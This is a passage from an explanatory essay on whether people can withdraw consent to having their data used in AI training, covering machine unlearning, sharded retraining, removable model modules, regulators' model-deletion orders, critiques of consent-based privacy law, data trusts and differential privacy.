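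Researchers also still rely on limited tests. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) used the TOFU benchmark with two models from 2023, which are tiny by current standards. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), most of the theory of unlearning covers simpler kinds of model, and the accuracy and certifiability of most methods remain poorly understood. The weights probably also hold too little about a single message, such as Ana's forum post, for any test to detect, so neither she nor a regulator could tell whether a model had unlearned it.

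Publishing a corrected version can even reveal what the model was meant to forget. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers identified this data by comparing a model's behaviour before and after unlearning. If a company publishes both sets of weights, Ana's withdrawal may draw attention to the chats she wanted to keep private.

### Training again, and training in shards

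Retraining from scratch without Ana's chats removes their influence with certainty. Nobody can confirm that the company left them out by comparing weights, since two runs on the same data produce different weights, so a regulator would have to check the company's records of what went into the run. Retraining does not change copies of the old weights that others have downloaded, or models already trained on the old model's answers. It is also far too expensive to repeat for each person who withdraws.

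Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to reduce the computation needed for retraining after someone withdraws consent. The developer divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. When someone withdraws, only the model for her shard needs retraining. The developer can shorten retraining further by dividing each shard into slices, adding them one at a time during training and saving the weights before each addition. Retraining can then start from the weights saved just before the slice containing the withdrawn record was added. For a single request, slicing makes retraining at most about 1.5 times faster on average.

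With 20 shards, one request means retraining on 5 per cent of the data. Requests that arrive together usually fall into different shards, however. If N is the number of records, S the number of shards and K the number of requests, the expected number of records to retrain on is

N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

With 20 shards, the chance that 50 requests all miss a given shard is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, so handling the requests together means retraining on about 92 per cent of the data. Handling them one at a time would mean 50 rounds of retraining on 5 per cent of the data, which adds up to two and a half complete training runs. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings disappear once the requests exceed about three times the number of shards, which is 60 here. They expected around one request per million records, but a chatbot company with a million users could easily receive 60 in a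 month.

The formula also assumes that each request concerns a single record. If the company scattered Ana's chats across all 20 shards, her withdrawal alone would require retraining every model. To avoid this, the company would have to keep each user's chats in one shard. Her friends' chats about her could still be in any shard.

More shards would reduce the work of retraining but leave each model with less data to learn from. On simple tasks, such as recognising house numbers in photographs, using 20 shards lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and using more than 20 lowered it by over 5. On ImageNet, a harder test with a thousand kinds of object, 20 shards lowered accuracy by 19.45 points and made retraining only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. The loss was much smaller when the researchers started from a model already trained on public data and used shards only to adapt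 it to a new task. A chatbot company could likewise use shards only for its users' chats, but withdrawals would then not cover the data used to train the underlying model.

Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest putting the data of people who are likely to withdraw into small shards of their own. This would reduce the computing needed, but the company would have to predict who will withdraw, and the researchers warn that it may make the model less fair to those groups.

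*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that the guarantee holds only if people's requests do not depend on what the model has produced, but Ana might withdraw because an assistant mentioned her illness. The paper shows that choosing the shards independently of one another can extend deletion guarantees to such requests. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes attacks that can succeed even when a company retrains perfectly after each deletion, and discusses stricter definitions, including one based on differential privacy.

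### The case against relying on unlearning

Bogen and colleagues argue that better methods alone would not solve the problems with unlearning. Suppressing a model's answers leaves the training data's influence in the weights, and removing the data does not guarantee different answers. A model retrained without a person's phone number could still generate it from what it has learned about numbers in general. It could also infer Ana's illness from facts that a user supplies in a question. Removing more data to prevent this damages the model's other knowledge. They conclude that courts and regulators should expect reasonable efforts instead of perfect results, and doubt that the technology will improve much soon.

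Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) are more hopeful. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, they argue that unlearning could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act if researchers solve the technical problems and policymakers clarify the law. Both papers describe large gaps between what unlearning does and what the law might require, and they differ mainly over how far research can close them.

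Bogen and colleagues themselves offer a better reply here. They accept that removing the data may be enough when the complaint is a lack of consent, even if the model can still make inferences about the person from other people's data. Most of their examples concern promises about what a model will never output. A person who withdraws consent to training asks only that the company stop using her data. Retraining without it does that, so the main objection is then the cost of retraining.

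### Models with removable parts

The work needed to remove data from a trained model depends partly on how the developer built it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model whose owners can switch off parts of its training data. The developers first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of general web text. Each data owner then takes a copy, freezes it, and trains an additional module on its own data without showing the data to anyone. A router chooses which modules to use for each token. Because no other module has trained on that owner's data, deleting the module and its entry in the router removes the data's influence without further training.

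The researchers simulated seven data owners, with collections such as news, computer code and Reddit posts. Across 31 tasks, the average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined one. In a smaller test with four collections, the modular model scored 47.8, against 46.3 for a conventional model trained with the same computing power and 51.5 for one trained on all the data with twice the computing power. When the researchers removed the news module, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well on unrelated tasks. The loss in performance from making data removable was therefore fairly small in these experiments, at least for a model of this size.

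The design suits a newspaper much better than a single person. If Ana had posted on Reddit, switching off the Reddit module would remove everyone else's posts too. She could not have her own module, because each one trained on 50 billion tokens, far more than a lifetime of chats. The developer could retrain the Reddit module without her posts. That would take 50 billion tokens, about 3.6 per cent of the 1.4 trillion used for the whole model. But her forum message would probably be in the public part, which consists of web pages from Common Crawl and which nobody can switch off. The owner of a collection also decides whether to remove its module.

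Modules can also leak data. Shi and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many the models completed almost word for word. A public model that had never trained on the documents completed 0.1 per cent, a model trained on them 1.6 per cent, and the combined model 0.7 per cent. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy. Someone who has downloaded the complete model can keep using a module after its owner withdraws it.

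### What authorities can order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company it had accused of using people's pictures to develop facial recognition and of keeping pictures it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those pictures and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. In 2022 the FTC required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it imposed similar terms on Ring, Amazon's home camera company, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which also had to tell other companies to delete its customers' images and anything they had developed from them.

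The companies accepted these orders in settlements, and none of the orders involved a chatbot. King and colleagues found in 2025 that the FTC had not yet taken action against any large developer of language models over privacy. Deleting a model that hundreds of millions of people use would affect far more people than the Everalbum order did. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to delete a whole model because one person has asked for erasure.

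European regulators can, at least in principle, order a company to erase a model it trained unlawfully. According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a regulator can fine the company, restrict its use of the data for a time or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, as long as this is proportionate. The regulator can consider whether the company could repair the breach in other ways, such as by retraining.

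The Opinion also covers the use of unlawfully trained models. If the model contains personal data and its developer runs it, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If another company runs it, that company should have appropriately checked whether the developer broke the law. If the developer made the model truly anonymous before anyone used it, the breach does not make running it unlawful, although the regulator can still punish the training. A developer can therefore ignore people's refusals and keep a valuable model, as long as it contains no personal data about them. If Westin's claim covers use as well as disclosure, this is a serious gap.

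These powers apply to unlawful training, and Ana's withdrawal does not make last year's training on her chats unlawful. They would help her if the company had never had valid consent, or had trained on her forum message after she successfully objected.

### Whether stopping future use is enough

Most settings that let people opt out of training apply only to future use. This is arguably consistent with Westin's claim that people should determine when information about them is communicated, because they cannot take back ordinary disclosures either. If Ana tells her sister about her illness and later regrets it, her sister still knows. Ana can only stop telling her more and ask her not to repeat it. By this comparison, a company that deletes the chats, leaves them out of new models and filters its models' answers has done about as much as a considerate sister could.

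The comparison is too favorable to the company. Ana's sister could not have avoided remembering, but the company chose to train on the chats in a way it cannot easily undo. It could have waited, trained in shards, or used only data from people willing to make a permanent decision. It also earns money from the model every day.

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Participants can leave a study at any time, but in clinical trials that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees, researchers keep the data they collected before a participant left. The EU's rules on clinical trials also allow researchers to keep using such data. Otherwise, if patients who suffered side effects withdrew their data, a dangerous drug would look safer than it is, and future patients would be harmed.

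This argument is much weaker for AI training. Leaving Ana's chats out of the training data would harm nobody and would not make a language model less accurate about anything in particular. The company keeps her data's influence in the model mainly because removing it costs money. A trial also has an approved purpose and an ethics committee, and its published results describe groups, while a chatbot can answer questions about individuals.

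UK Biobank stores health data from about half a million volunteers for many kinds of research. Volunteers can choose "no further use", which keeps their data out of new studies but leaves finished analyses in place. The equivalent for AI training is to delete a user's chats and leave them out of the next model. But unlike a finished study, the old model would continue to produce new answers, so to match what UK Biobank offers, the company would also have to retire that model within a reasonable time.

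The law supports a similar distinction. If the weights contain personal data about Ana, her withdrawal removes the consent that allowed the company to store and run the model, so the company needs another legal ground or has to remove the data. If the weights contain nothing about her, only the past training involved her data, and stopping future use is enough to honor her withdrawal. The second case is more likely for most people's chats, but only the company can test this properly.

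The case for limiting withdrawal to future uses is even weaker for scraped pages. It depends on the person having once agreed, and Ana never agreed to the use of her forum message. Applying her refusal only from today would treat her twelve years of silence as permission.

Companies that publish their weights cannot offer meaningful withdrawal once people have downloaded the weights. They could at least disclose this before asking for consent, since someone who is happy to let a company use her chats for a year may not want to give them up permanently. Companies could also wait a few months between collecting chats and training on them. The EDPB recommends such a delay for training based on legitimate interest. The delay would also help people who have consented, because if they withdraw before the training run, the company only has to delete their chats.

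## Alternatives to a choice by each individual

To keep everything about herself out of AI training, Ana would have to find the setting in each chatbot she uses, avoid the feedback buttons, fill in Meta's objection form and guess which developers have copied the patients' forum. She would also have to persuade her friends to do the same. Many legal scholars think a law that depends on her doing all this cannot protect her, and would rather limit what companies may do even when people consent.

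### Too many decisions

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2013) calls the present approach "privacy self-management", because the law gives people rights and leaves them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use of their data. He accepts that these rights are necessary but argues that the law relies on them too heavily. Too many organisations use a person's data for her to deal with each one separately. Harm can also come from combining pieces of information that several organisations gather over years, and she cannot foresee the combination when she gives away the first piece.

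Reading privacy policies would already take too long. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) cites a 2008 estimate of about 201 hours a year per person, or five working weeks. The average policy then had 2,514 words. By 2018 the policies of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964. People who skip the policies often assume they offer more protection than they do. In a Pew survey, 52 per cent wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects confidential.

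A diligent reader of privacy notices would still lack most of the facts needed to make a decision. Solove has studied privacy for more than twenty-five years and writes that he does not know enough to decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To judge the risk, he would have to question the company's engineers, read its contracts and internal assessments, and examine its algorithms and the data it trains them on.

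When the company asks Ana for her chats to train an AI model, it lacks some of the facts too. It cannot know what people will ask the finished model, or whether researchers will find a new way to extract training text. It could tell her this, and some people would still agree, but they would be trusting the company more than deciding "to what extent" others learn about them.

Solove also argues that a clearer yes can leave people worse off, which is a problem for supporters of opt-in. Hardly anyone believes that silence is real consent, so a company that relies on it has some reason to be careful. Once people have clicked "accept", as they do to dismiss cookie banners, the company has a record of their agreement and may feel free to do more. This is a good reason not to treat a click as permission for everything, but a weaker reason to prefer opt-out, because companies that rely on silence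 are not obviously careful. For example, when Anthropic moved to opt-out in 2025, it began keeping chats for five years if users allowed training.

### Why people give control away

Solove and Hartzog (2024), in *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control*, call Westin perhaps the most influential architect of the "Individual Control Model" and use Franz Kafka's fiction to explain why it fails. In *The Trial*, a court arrests Josef K. without telling him why, and he accepts its authority up to his own execution. Solove and Hartzog think people treat technology companies similarly. They predict that if the law gives people opt-in rights, companies will lure them into opting in, and if it gives them property rights, they will sell their data for trinkets. People may then blame themselves, as they often did in a study by Yafit Lev-Aretz and Aileen Nielsen when someone used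 their data in ways they had not expected.

Fiction is weak evidence about chatbot users, and Solove and Hartzog concede that Kafka exaggerates. They also cite psychological research, such as Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. In an interview, *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2024), Hartzog says he and Solove discussed whether badly designed systems set people up to fail or people tend to betray themselves, and decided it was perhaps a little of both.

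If people surrender their data mostly because of how the systems are designed, better settings would help, but if they would do so under any system, no consent rule can work. The interviews with ChatGPT users in 2023 suggest that the systems are to blame, since most participants liked the option to refuse training but had not known about it. Hartzog's other complaint, that control is illusory because companies choose the options and offer only those they can accept, fits the chatbots better. The 2026 audit of AI products supports him, since companies let users refuse training far more often than they let them refuse human review.

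### Duties that apply whatever people agree to

Solove and Hartzog want the law to control organisations instead of helping individuals manage them. Their main proposal borrows from fiduciary law, which governs people, such as trustees, who hold power over someone who relies on them. It would bar companies that hold people's data from acting against those people's best interests.

Solove's *Murky Consent* turns this into four duties for companies that rely on consent:

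- They must ask in a way that suits the risk. A notice may be enough for a harmless use, while a dangerous one needs opt-in or a warning that slows people down.
- They must not use data in ways that people would not reasonably expect.
- They must put people's interests before their own.
- They must not create an unreasonable risk for individuals or society.

Consent obtained in breach of these duties would be invalid, much as a supermarket cannot sell tainted food to a customer who agrees to buy it. Solove gives AI training as an example of the duty about expectations. A company that adds training to its privacy notice could not rely on consent if the new use would surprise a reasonable person, even if users clicked to accept the notice.

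However, companies can influence what people expect. Austin describes a 2009 decision in which Canada's privacy commissioner accepted Facebook's default of sharing with friends and networks, because people who joined Facebook expected to share. Facebook had helped create that expectation. If every chatbot company trains on chats for long enough, users will expect that too. Solove tries to avoid this problem by judging expectations against an idealised account of social norms, but a regulator would then have to decide what the ideal is.

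If the duty to put users first applied to each person separately, a company could train only on the chats of people who want to help, which amounts to opt-in. Ana, for example, would get practically the same assistant if the company left out her chats alone, so even a small risk of a leak makes leaving them out better for her. If the duty applied to users as a group, the company could train on their chats with good safeguards, since they all gain from a better assistant.

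Solove and Hartzog say the GDPR still depends too much on individual control, although it also imposes duties on companies. This is only partly true of AI training, because most developers rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. European regulators made Meta notify people and filter its data, and Meta then trained on the public posts of everyone who did not object. Duties can therefore protect people less than a consent rule would. Solove and Hartzog can answer that the European duties are so vague that companies can meet them with perfunctory paperwork.

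Other critics would rather make companies pay for harm. According to Solow-Niederman (2024), Ignacio Cofone's book *The Privacy Fallacy* (2023) argues that privacy law is wrongly modelled on contracts and should draw on tort law, under which people sue for injuries. Liability could cover inferences that Ana's consent cannot. If a chatbot tells her employer about her illness, she could have a claim even if the model worked it out from other people's data. But she could sue only after the harm was done, and only if she learned what the chatbot had told him.

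Austin's comparison with driving shows how the law could act before anyone is harmed. Drivers who cause accidents pay damages, but most countries also enforce speed limits, even when a speeding driver injures nobody. Regulators could likewise require developers to remove duplicates from training data and test for memorisation before release. Schneier on Security's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026) reports that Solove now recommends a mixture of these measures. He wants strict limits on how much data companies collect, fiduciary duties, liability for negligent design and harmful algorithms, and reviews of new technology by several affected groups. He compares this with how the law treats food and drug companies.

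When Hendrix asked who would decide what is good for society, Hartzog replied that lawmakers should not have unlimited discretion, and that they could build on values the law already protects, such as honesty and fair dealing. He also wants to leave room for individual choice. Solove agrees, because some people gladly exchange their data for a benefit, and a government that decided every use in advance would override them. The critics therefore keep consent as a limited permission that people can revoke.

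### The defence of control

Birnhack (2023), in *In Defense of Privacy-As-Control (Properly Understood)*, remarks that American privacy scholars roll their eyes when someone mentions privacy as control, while Europeans nod. In his full article of the same title (2026), he accepts that people have little control in practice. He argues that the critics mistake one failing mechanism, consent, for the whole idea, and that they wrongly infer from its frequent failure that people ought not to have control.

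The point about inference is good, but it works better against some failures than others. The remedy for confusing settings is clearer settings. But if nobody could ever decide about thousands of companies, a rule that expects people to do so is unreasonable, however attractive the ideal. Ana can probably make a sensible decision about the one assistant she uses every day, but not about every developer that runs a crawler.

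Birnhack describes control as continuing after someone hands over her data, because the law creates "data meeting points" at which she can exercise it again. Under European law, for example, she can ask a chatbot company for a copy of her data, have it corrected, object to its use or withdraw her consent. This account is close to Westin's, in which people keep adjusting how much they disclose. It is weakest when applied to the trained model, because a person who can find her data in a company's records may have no way to find it in the model's weights.

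Birnhack also rejects the idea that control means ownership, and he suggests that control could supply what Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity lacks. Her theory can explain why copying the patients' forum breaks its norms, and control adds a reason why Ana should have a say in whether the forum is copied.

In *Information Privacy and the Critique of Control*, one of a set of replies to Cofone in a Canadian law journal, Zeitouni (2026) separates three criticisms that often appear together: notices and choices do not work, people cannot manage their own data in modern conditions, and control should not be a central value of privacy law. She accepts much of the case against consent but rejects the third criticism. She draws on social and behavioural science to argue that feeling in control matters for people's autonomy and sense of self, and she wants the law to support it alongside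 protections that apply to everyone.

Feeling in control can also make people careless. Solove and Hartzog cite a 2012 study by Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein, in which technology meant to give people more control over their information led them to reveal more of it. A prominent switch labelled "use my chats for training" could likewise lead Ana to reveal more, even though it doesn't limit human review of her chats. Zeitouni's combination partly addresses this problem, because general protections would still apply to people who felt too reassured by the switch.

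Austin looks for a middle way in Westin's own book. She compares people making choices about their data to shoppers in a "food desert", a neighbourhood whose shops sell no fresh fruit or vegetables. Better nutritional labels would not help these shoppers, because the shops don't stock the healthy option. Similarly, clearer consent forms do little if every available service collects the same data. In her view, the law should make sure that people can actually choose solitude, intimacy, anonymity or reserve.

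She suggests borrowing the standard from human rights law that an employer must accommodate a person with a disability up to the point of "undue hardship". Under this rule, a dominant chatbot company would have to offer a version that does not train on chats, and perhaps one that needs no account, unless it could prove that the burden was too great. Most large companies already offer the first version, so the harder part of her proposal is requiring what they do not yet offer, such as freedom from human review. The proposal would also do little to protect Ana's forum message, because she was not choosing a service from the developer that copied it.

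### Bans on certain data

A legislature can avoid the problem of consent by forbidding a use altogether. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or security cameras, so the people pictured do not have to opt out. Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger want to ban facial recognition itself because they think its dangers outweigh its benefits.

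Bans are easier to enforce than consent rules in one respect. A regulator enforcing a ban on training on a patients' forum has to look for one website in the developer's records, while a regulator checking consent needs to know what each person on the forum agreed to.

A ban can keep Ana's illness out of a model, but it gives her no say. Austin objects to "no-go zones", kinds of data that companies may not use even with consent, because they force privacy on people. Westin thought people could have too much privacy as well as too little, and that each person was the best judge of the balance. A patient with a rare disease might want a model to learn from her case, especially if few others have described it. Austin would give such a patient clear information and a protective default. She would reserve absolute limits for uses that nobody has agreed to, such as police access to data held by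 companies. She notes that Canada already forbids anyone to use a census form as evidence in court.

That distinction suits AI training well. If developers may not scrape health forums but may accept the same messages from patients who offer them, the ban takes no decision away from anyone. It works like an opt-in rule, but developers don't have to find the writers, which would be impossible. A ban on using health chats even when the user agrees does take a decision away, so it needs a stronger justification.

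Hartzog would point to the effects on other people as a reason not to leave the choice to each individual. In his example, he asks relatives not to take DNA tests because the results would also reveal something about him, but they take them anyway. Similarly, Ana's chats may describe her sister's illness. But a developer could protect the sister by removing information about third parties or refusing to train on chats that contain it, and Ana could still contribute what concerns only herself.

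Legislators can also ban certain uses of a trained model. A rule against employers using a model to predict who is ill would protect Ana even if the model had been trained only on volunteers' data.

### Trusts and representatives

People could also decide together. In a data trust, members give their data, or their rights over it, to trustees who must act in the members' interests. In 2019 Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, proposed a range of such trusts with different terms, so that people could join the one whose policy they preferred and move if they changed their minds. One trust might license its members' data only for medical research, while another might refuse all AI training.

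Ana would then make one decision instead of hundreds. The trustees would have time to read contracts and money for technical advice. They could also bargain, because a developer might notice losing every patients' forum in a language, even though it would not notice losing one message among trillions of tokens. Trusts also give patients who share only a disease a procedure for deciding together. Without one, they can hardly use the claim that Westin gave to groups.

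Arthur Miller criticised a trust of this kind in Washington in his 1969 article. His objections to treating personal information as property are also a good test of today's proposals. A large trust would reduce the unequal bargaining power that worried him, though its members would still have to choose trustees and watch them. His point that privacy is about peace of mind rather than a commodity counts against a trust funded by licence fees, because its trustees have a reason to approve licences. A trust funded by its members avoids this conflict of interest but will probably attract fewer people.

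The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since 2023, requires intermediaries that help people exercise their data rights to act in those people's best interest and prohibits them from using the data for their own purposes.

A trust also has to decide what to do about members who do not vote. Suppose a forum has 400 members, of whom 60 vote to license its posts to a developer, 20 vote against and 320 never answer. If a majority of voters decides for everyone, the trust licenses the posts of all 400 members, including 340 who did not agree. If only members who voted yes are included, it licenses the posts of 60 people. The trust therefore faces the same choice between opt-out and opt-in, although trustees who owe loyalty to members are more likely than a developer to settle it in the members' interest.

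European law makes it easier for groups to complain on people's behalf than to consent for them. Individuals can authorise a non-profit organisation such as noyb to bring complaints for them. Consent has to be specific and informed, and a general authority for trustees to accept whatever they think best would be unlikely to meet that standard. A trust could instead advise its members, pass on their refusals and negotiate terms that each of them then accepts.

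Collective decisions could also make withdrawal more practical. No individual has enough text to train a removable module like those in FlexOlmo, but a federation of patient groups might. If its members voted to leave, the developer could remove the module in one step, at least from copies of the model it still controlled. If only Ana left the federation, the module would keep what it had learned from her text until the developer retrained it.

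### How differential privacy works

The remaining approach limits what a model can reveal about any record, without requiring a decision from anyone. Differential privacy compares two runs of the same training procedure, one on a dataset D and another on a dataset D′ that differs in one record. Training involves chance, so each run could produce many different models. The procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

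P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Suppose a model trained without Ana's record has a 1 per cent chance of answering that she has cancer, perhaps as a guess. The table shows the highest chance the definition allows if her record is included, ignoring δ.

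| ε | Highest chance with her record |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | No limit |

These are upper limits on leakage, and real models usually leak much less. They also allow a model to learn general facts, such as the link between smoking and cancer in Dwork's example.

Developers achieve this by changing the training step. Instead of working only with the average gradient of many texts, they compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each text, shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length, and add random noise to the sum:

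θ ← θ − (η/B)(Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise)

B is the number of texts in the step. Shortening the gradients limits how far any single text can push the weights, and the noise hides whether a push of that size came from Ana's message. The noise also makes it harder for the model to learn what it should. Developers can reduce this effect by processing more texts in each step, because the sum grows while the noise stays the same size, but that takes more computing power.

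In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights trained from the start with differential privacy. Google reported an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. When researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of training texts, they found no detectable memorisation. The loss of quality was large, however, and Google put VaultGemma's usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

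### One sequence is not one person

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is several hundred words of text. Google splits long documents into several sequences and combines short documents into one. Ana's forum message is short enough to fit in one sequence, so it gets the full protection if it appears only once in the training data.

Her chats would fill many sequences. Under differential privacy, the ε for two sequences together is twice the ε for one, so the ceiling in the example rises from 7.4 to about 55 per cent. For three sequences, ε is 6, and the definition no longer limits the probability of an outcome that had a 1 per cent chance. Google acknowledges that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in a single sequence, but may be able to supply one that appears in many.

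A company can instead protect an account by limiting one user's total contribution. Google did something similar in 2022 for a Spanish-language model that predicts the next word on its phone keyboard. The guarantee covered all the data that any one phone had contributed, which is a broader unit, but its ε of about 9 is a much weaker limit.

Protecting a person's account still leaves information about them in other people's accounts unprotected. If three of Ana's friends ask a chatbot how to support her through treatment, her illness appears in three accounts that are not hers. To protect her fully, the developer would have to know which records mention her. On scraped pages, it would first have to work out who she is, and the same difficulty prevents it from asking her permission.

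### Whether a limit can replace permission

If a developer could make ε very small for everything about Ana, the model would come out almost exactly as though she had refused. She may then seem to have nothing left to refuse. On the narrow reading of Westin, under which information is communicated only when someone learns it, the developer would come close to respecting her claim without asking her. Differential privacy would also protect people whom no consent rule can reach, such as the writers on abandoned forums.

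The same reasoning would apply to everyone else in the training data. Although each person's record makes almost no difference to the model, the model could not exist without the records as a whole. A single vote hardly ever changes an election, but that does not allow the authorities to cast it for the voter. If Westin's claim includes a say over what a company does with a person's words, limiting the influence of those words does not give the person that say.

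Westin's tolerance of opinion polls supports this distinction. Differential privacy is a more precise version of the pollsters' promise of confidentiality. But people could also decline to answer a pollster, and the writers on the forum had no chance to decline.

The mathematical guarantee also covers only what comes out of training. The developer still holds the original text, which its employees may read, a thief may steal or a court may order it to keep. The developer also chooses ε, and so decides whether Ana's record may raise a risk from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent or to 7.4 per cent. That is a decision about "to what extent" others may learn about her, and most people would never know that the developer had made it for them.

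Differential privacy can still change which default is fair. In the example of the million chatbot users, 100,000 change the setting whatever the default. Someone who thinks including an unwilling person is three times as bad as leaving out a willing one should prefer opt-out only if more than 70 per cent of users are willing. At 70 per cent, opt-in leaves out 600,000 willing people and opt-out includes 200,000 unwilling ones. One reason for the threefold weighting was that a person cannot easily get her chats out of a trained model. If private training limits what the model retains about each user so well that the two mistakes become equally bad, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Users would still need to know about the training and be able to refuse it, but a company that offered a strong guarantee for each account would have a better case for an opt-out default.
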